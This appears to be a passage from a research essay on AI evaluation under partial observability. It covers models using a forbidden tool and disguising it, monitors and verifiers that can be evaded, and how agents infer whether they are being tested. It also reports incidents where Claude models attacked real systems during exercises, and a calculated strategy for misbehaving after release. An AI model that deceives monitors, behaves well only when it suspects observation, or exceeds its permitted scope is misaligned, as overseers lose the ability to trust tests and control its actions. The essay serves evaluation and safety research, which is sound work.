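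The most direct test comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. In one of their tasks, SearchQA, a model answers questions with the help of a search tool. It also has access to a forbidden tool that supplies the correct answers, and the ordinary reward doesn't penalise its use. Li and colleagues compared training on this reward alone with training that adds a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of each attempt:

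| Use of the forbidden tool in SearchQA | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Trained on the ordinary reward | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Trained with a fixed monitor that gives verdicts | 100.0% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| Trained with a monitor that also learns | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After training on the ordinary reward, the models passed off the forbidden tool's output as normal search results in only about 5% to 15% of cases. Much of what the paper calls deception was therefore undisguised rule-breaking that the reward did not penalise. The paper also describes deception as reaching nearly 100% on all tasks after such training, but its own results show that the rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 69% to 31% in a role-playing task where models could conceal mistakes or bad motives.

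### Checking more of the behaviour

The learning monitor of Li and colleagues earns reward for exposing deception. A third model, the verifier, decides whether each accusation is justified, and the agent loses reward for every accusation it upholds. Against a fixed monitor, deception often fell at first and then returned, as the agent came across behaviour that the monitor missed and training reinforced it. A monitor that keeps learning can adapt to such behaviour. Even a monitor with 3 billion parameters kept the 8-billion-parameter agent from using the forbidden tool.

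Training each agent to find deception in its own reasoning also reduced forbidden tool use in SearchQA to zero, but those agents gave fewer correct answers than before training. With the learning monitor, the share of questions answered correctly without the forbidden tool rose from 33.2% to 47.4% for the largest model, and rose more for the other two.

Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors, then in every equilibrium of their game the monitor reports correctly and the agent doesn't deceive. In the CUDA example at 50% suspicion, suppressing errors looks better than normal logging by 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, so an average penalty above 1 would reverse the choice.

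The guarantee still holds if the verifier makes some errors, provided that the penalty is still sufficient and the expected error on any single input is less than half the score for a correct accusation. Li and colleagues report that their verifiers meet this limit, though one does so narrowly, at 0.485 against 0.5. However, they calculate these figures from average error rates, while the theorem concerns the worst case, and an agent is likely to find the inputs on which the verifier does worst during training. When they removed a simple check that the monitor's quotations appear in the record, the verifier accepted about half of all false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time.

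This method also avoids the problem of the evaluator's partial view by assuming that someone can see the rest. The monitor reads a complete record, including every use of the forbidden tool. The method would help much less if the agent's actions left no record, or if neither the monitor nor the verifier could recognise the vulnerability.

Lang and colleagues mention two other ways to give evaluators more information. Evaluators could question the agent about the parts of the state that matter to them, but this requires getting truthful answers about what the agent knows, in terms people understand, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. Another option is to combine many quick judgements based on partial views with a few time-consuming ones based on a full investigation.

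There is some evidence that a few good checks help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse in accuracy. Those checks took little effort because the answers already existed, and fully investigating a long software project would take far more. Occasional checks also work best when the agent can't tell which attempts will be checked, because otherwise it might behave well on those and exploit the evaluator's partial view on the rest.

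## What can tests show if the agent must infer whether it is being tested?

A safety test is informative about real use only to the extent that the agent behaves the same way in both. Testers can tell the agent which one it is in, but they may be lying, so the agent has to judge from its history. We can therefore treat whether the agent is being tested as a hidden part of the state, like the tiger's position. Most of the studies below don't use POMDP vocabulary, and this interpretation of their results is ours.

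Suppose that tests and real uses are equally likely, and that some cue, such as an oddly tidy file system, appears in 90% of tests and 10% of real uses. Bayes' rule gives

P(test | cue) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and, in the same way, P(test | no cue) = 0.1. Now take a policy that is careful only when a test is more likely than not, and otherwise does something harmful. It is careful exactly when it sees the cue, so it fails in 10% of tests and 90% of real uses.

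The result also depends on how common the agent takes tests to be before it sees any cue:

| Agent's prior probability of a test | When it is careful | Failures in tests | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Never | 100% | 100% |
| Between 10% and 90% | Only when it sees the cue | 10% | 90% |
| Above 90% | Always | 0% | 0% |

The test results are misleading only in the middle row, where the cue is strong enough to change what the agent does. Many weak cues together can have the same effect. If each of 101 independent cues appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real uses, an agent that guesses it is being tested whenever most of the cues appear is right about 98% of the time.

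### When test results carry over

Let P_test(h) and P_use(h) be the probabilities of history h in tests and in real use, and let f(h) be the probability that the agent does something harmful after h. The agent has only the history to go on, so f is the same function in both settings. The difference between the two failure rates is

F_test − F_use = Σₕ [P_test(h) − P_use(h)] f(h)

This is zero if every history is as likely in tests as in real use. It is also zero if f(h) depends only on features of the history that are equally common in both, such as the kind of task. Test results therefore carry over if the histories are distributed alike, or if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the ways in which they differ. If neither holds exactly, the gap is still limited:

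|F_test − F_use| ≤ D × (f_max − f_min), where D = ½ Σₕ |P_test(h) − P_use(h)|

D, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the example, D is 0.8 and f ranges from 0 to 1, so the gap of 80 percentage points is the largest possible.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closest to treating the problem as a POMDP. In its setting, the agent infers a hidden variable from its whole history, and the paper bounds the gap using the mutual information I between the history and that variable. If harm ranges from 0 to B, the gap is at most B√(2I). For the example, I is 0.368 and the bound is 0.86, slightly above the true gap of 0.8.

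The theorem needs two conditions that its statement leaves out. First, the same action must count as equally harmful in tests and in real use, although the definitions allow the harm to differ. Second, an interaction must be equally likely to be a test or real use before the agent sees any cue. If only 1% of interactions are tests, the formula gives 0.19, but a policy that responds to the cue has a gap of 0.8.

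Tests can mislead even when the agent has no notion of being tested. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in tests but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose snow occurs in one test drive in 10,000 and in half of real drives, and an unsafe car always fails in it. Srivastava's bound implies that after 1,000 random test drives, no method of estimating the real failure rate can keep its average error below about 11 percentage points for both a safe car and an unsafe one. Testers would need about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing snow even once. If they know that snow matters, they can test in snow, but it is harder to test an agent while it believes that nobody is testing it.

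### Can models recognise tests?

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" both for a model's ability to recognise tests and for its tendency to mention them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines it as the ability. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best models reached an AUROC of 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real use, so 0.5 is chance. Measured ability depends on how researchers prompt the model, and using one fixed set of prompts for every model lowered AUROC by up to 0.08.

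The UK AI Security Institute tried to build tests that models could not recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. A second language model played the user and made up the results of the tested model's tool calls. The researchers based the set-up on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared the transcripts with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code.

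When the simulated environment used ordinary tasks taken from those records, models were close to chance at telling simulated transcripts from real ones, with the best model right 62% of the time. But they could still pick out the sabotage tests, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool output, from suspicion caused by the task. They argue that if real users set the same tasks, those tasks would raise the same suspicion in real use, so the test would still be representative.

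This argument follows from the condition above, but it requires the environment to be realistic for those tasks. The institute had no real records of the sensitive tasks, so it could check realism only on ordinary ones. A simulator that imitates routine coding well may be less convincing when it has to invent a company's secret research.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. When it reasoned before acting, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning.

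### Testing on real conversations

Tests can also start from real histories instead of invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model sees the kind of history it will see after release.

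Evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 was measured in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript by whether it came from a test. Monitors also checked the reasoning for mentions of a safety test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the overseers work.

| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts judged to be tests | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
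| Reasoning mentions a safety test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

If a policy relied on the first judgement, its rate of a given behaviour could differ by about 94 percentage points between traditional tests and real use. In simulated deployment, at most about 14% of transcripts looked like tests, which reduces the possible difference to about 9 points. However, this doesn't limit D itself, because a better detector might find differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

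Since the simulated conversations are a random sample of real ones, the rate of bad behaviour in them is also a forecast of the actual rate. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful where behaviour changed, correctly predicting the direction 84% of the time among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

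The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their sampling system and the real one.

A sample of conversations can also miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. New users may bring tasks that nobody gave the old model.

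Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a candidate model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. In a separate experiment on coding agents, another language model imitated the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls. A detector could barely tell the resulting transcripts from real ones. It mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

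Other developers have begun to use similar comparisons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as on prompts from real use, except in tests where users tried to get around its safeguards.

### What models represent and what they say

Counting how often a model mentions tests would be a good measure of its belief if models usually said what they inferred. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

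On 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The probe also didn't predict which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 and was mostly no better than for a random direction in the network, though a high correlation would have been hard to get with so few answers mentioning tests. But when the researchers pushed the network's activity towards the "evaluator" side, the models mentioned tests more often, so the probe's direction has some influence on what they say.

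The fact that a model does not mention being tested is therefore weak evidence that it has not recognised the test. The probe result is also limited, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, and a probe may pick up those differences even if the model has drawn no conclusion about being tested.

A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and reports that test detection and behaviour can diverge substantially. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour.

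Testers cannot rely on telling a model that it is in real use. When Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, the models still classified 15% to 55% of the exchanges as tests. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points, and versions trained to reason at length were more likely than the others to classify an exchange as a test.

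We should expect this from a Bayesian agent. The statement "you are talking to a real user" is an observation, and it is evidence of real use only if it is more common in real use than in tests. If testers routinely include it, a well-calibrated agent should ignore it. The models that doubted the statement in this experiment were right, since they were being tested.

Baek and colleagues use the result to question whether models that misbehave when they seem to be unobserved are scheming. They argue that a schemer should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so misbehaviour despite suspicion suggests another cause. They suggest that models may be acting out what safety researchers expect to see. But they measured suspicion and misbehaviour on different datasets, so they haven't shown that a model did both in the same exchange. If they are right, though, some models could behave worse in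 tests than in real use.

### Mistaking real systems for simulations

An agent can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. The company's fuller report in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

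In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet it was using as simulated.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in its reasoning during the incident. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's bias, because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't seen the prompt saying that everything was simulated, which gave the model a legitimate reason to start out doubtful.

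Enough evidence should overturn even a strong starting belief. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely if the system is real. After seven independent pieces, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of a real system. Such evidence isn't fully independent, because a very detailed simulation would produce all of it at once. The agent should therefore look for a test that such a simulation would fail, which Mythos 5 never did systematically. Another model did run tests, but it misread the results and attacked outside systems. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

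The experiments also separated Mythos 5's stated belief from its actions. When Anthropic added signs at one point in the transcript that the internet was real, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment about as often as before, around 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Over much of this range of evidence, the model's behaviour met the condition that it not depend on whether the model is being tested. The behaviour was reckless in both cases, so the condition makes test results informative but doesn't make an agent safe.

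In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Those statements also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

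The prior may be part of the explanation. Many training environments are simulations, so Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards thinking they are in one whenever they are unsure. A high prior probability of a test made the agent in the first example careful everywhere, but it makes an agent careless everywhere if that agent is careful only when it thinks its surroundings are real.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The hidden variable that mattered here was whether it had permission to engage with the target. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a banner prohibiting access reduced the rate at which it engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

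This kind of failure is difficult to test for safely. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating correctly that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore can't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

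### Should the belief matter at all?

One response is that an agent's good behaviour should not depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. For most harmful actions this is sound advice, even for an agent that cares only about consequences. Suppose an attack is worth 1 in a simulation and does damage worth 1,000 on a real system. If p is the probability that the system is real, attacking is worthwhile only if 1 − p > 1,000p, or p is below about 0.1%. The cue in the first example leaves p at 10%, so this agent would not attack with or without the cue. But four independent cues of the same strength would reduce p to about 0.015%, and the agent would attack, whereas a firm rule against such attacks would hold however small p became.

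However, a rule that ignored context entirely would go too far. Companies hire people to attack their own systems, and a security exercise is pointless if the agent refuses to attack anything. The rule should depend on whether the agent has permission, which testers can often state outright. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic added a reminder of the permitted scope just before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

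To find out whether an agent's behaviour depends on its belief, testers can keep the task fixed, change the cues and compare the results, as Anthropic did. This estimates f(h) for pairs of histories that differ only in the cue. Finding no difference is informative only if the change affected the agent's belief. If the agent recognises both versions as tests, testers learn nothing from the comparison about its behaviour in real use. They could use a probe to check whether the belief changed, or they could change it directly inside the network, although strong interventions there can make a model produce empty or degraded answers. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible histories.

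Developers could try to remove this dependence through training. Santos-Grueiro trains a model to do its task while making it hard for a small network to tell, from the model's final layer, which of two contexts the model is in. The experiments used two models and three kinds of bad behaviour: agreeing with a flat-earther, writing insecure code when the year is 2026, and revealing a secret in "debug mode". In five of the six combinations, the bad behaviour disappeared at some strength of training, though in the second model it sometimes returned at higher strengths. In one case, the bad behaviour continued when the small network's accuracy was already close to chance, so hiding the context from the network did not mean that the model had stopped using it. The contexts were also marked by simple cues, such as a date in the prompt, whereas tests differ from real use in many subtle ways.

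Anthropic had more direct success with tasks that can't be completed within the rules, where the model is rewarded for stopping. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these tasks scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released version, on a scale where 1 is best. But if all such training takes place in simulations the model can recognise, the reward doesn't depend on what the model would do outside them. Ghosh and colleagues' guessing agent had the same problem, because its training reward didn't depend on what it did after a mistake.

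If an agent really can't tell tests from real use, even one with bad goals has a reason to behave. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, recommend using game theory to design tests for such agents. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses games in which a developer releases an agent only if it behaves well in every simulated test. Suppose misbehaving after release is worth 1 to the agent and everything else is worth 0. There are n tests, and the agent can't tell them from real use or remember earlier ones. If it behaves well with probability q each time, its expected payoff is

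qⁿ(1 − q)

which is highest when q = n/(n + 1). With nine tests, the agent does best by behaving well 90% of the time, including after release. An agent that could count the tests would behave well in all nine and then misbehave with certainty.
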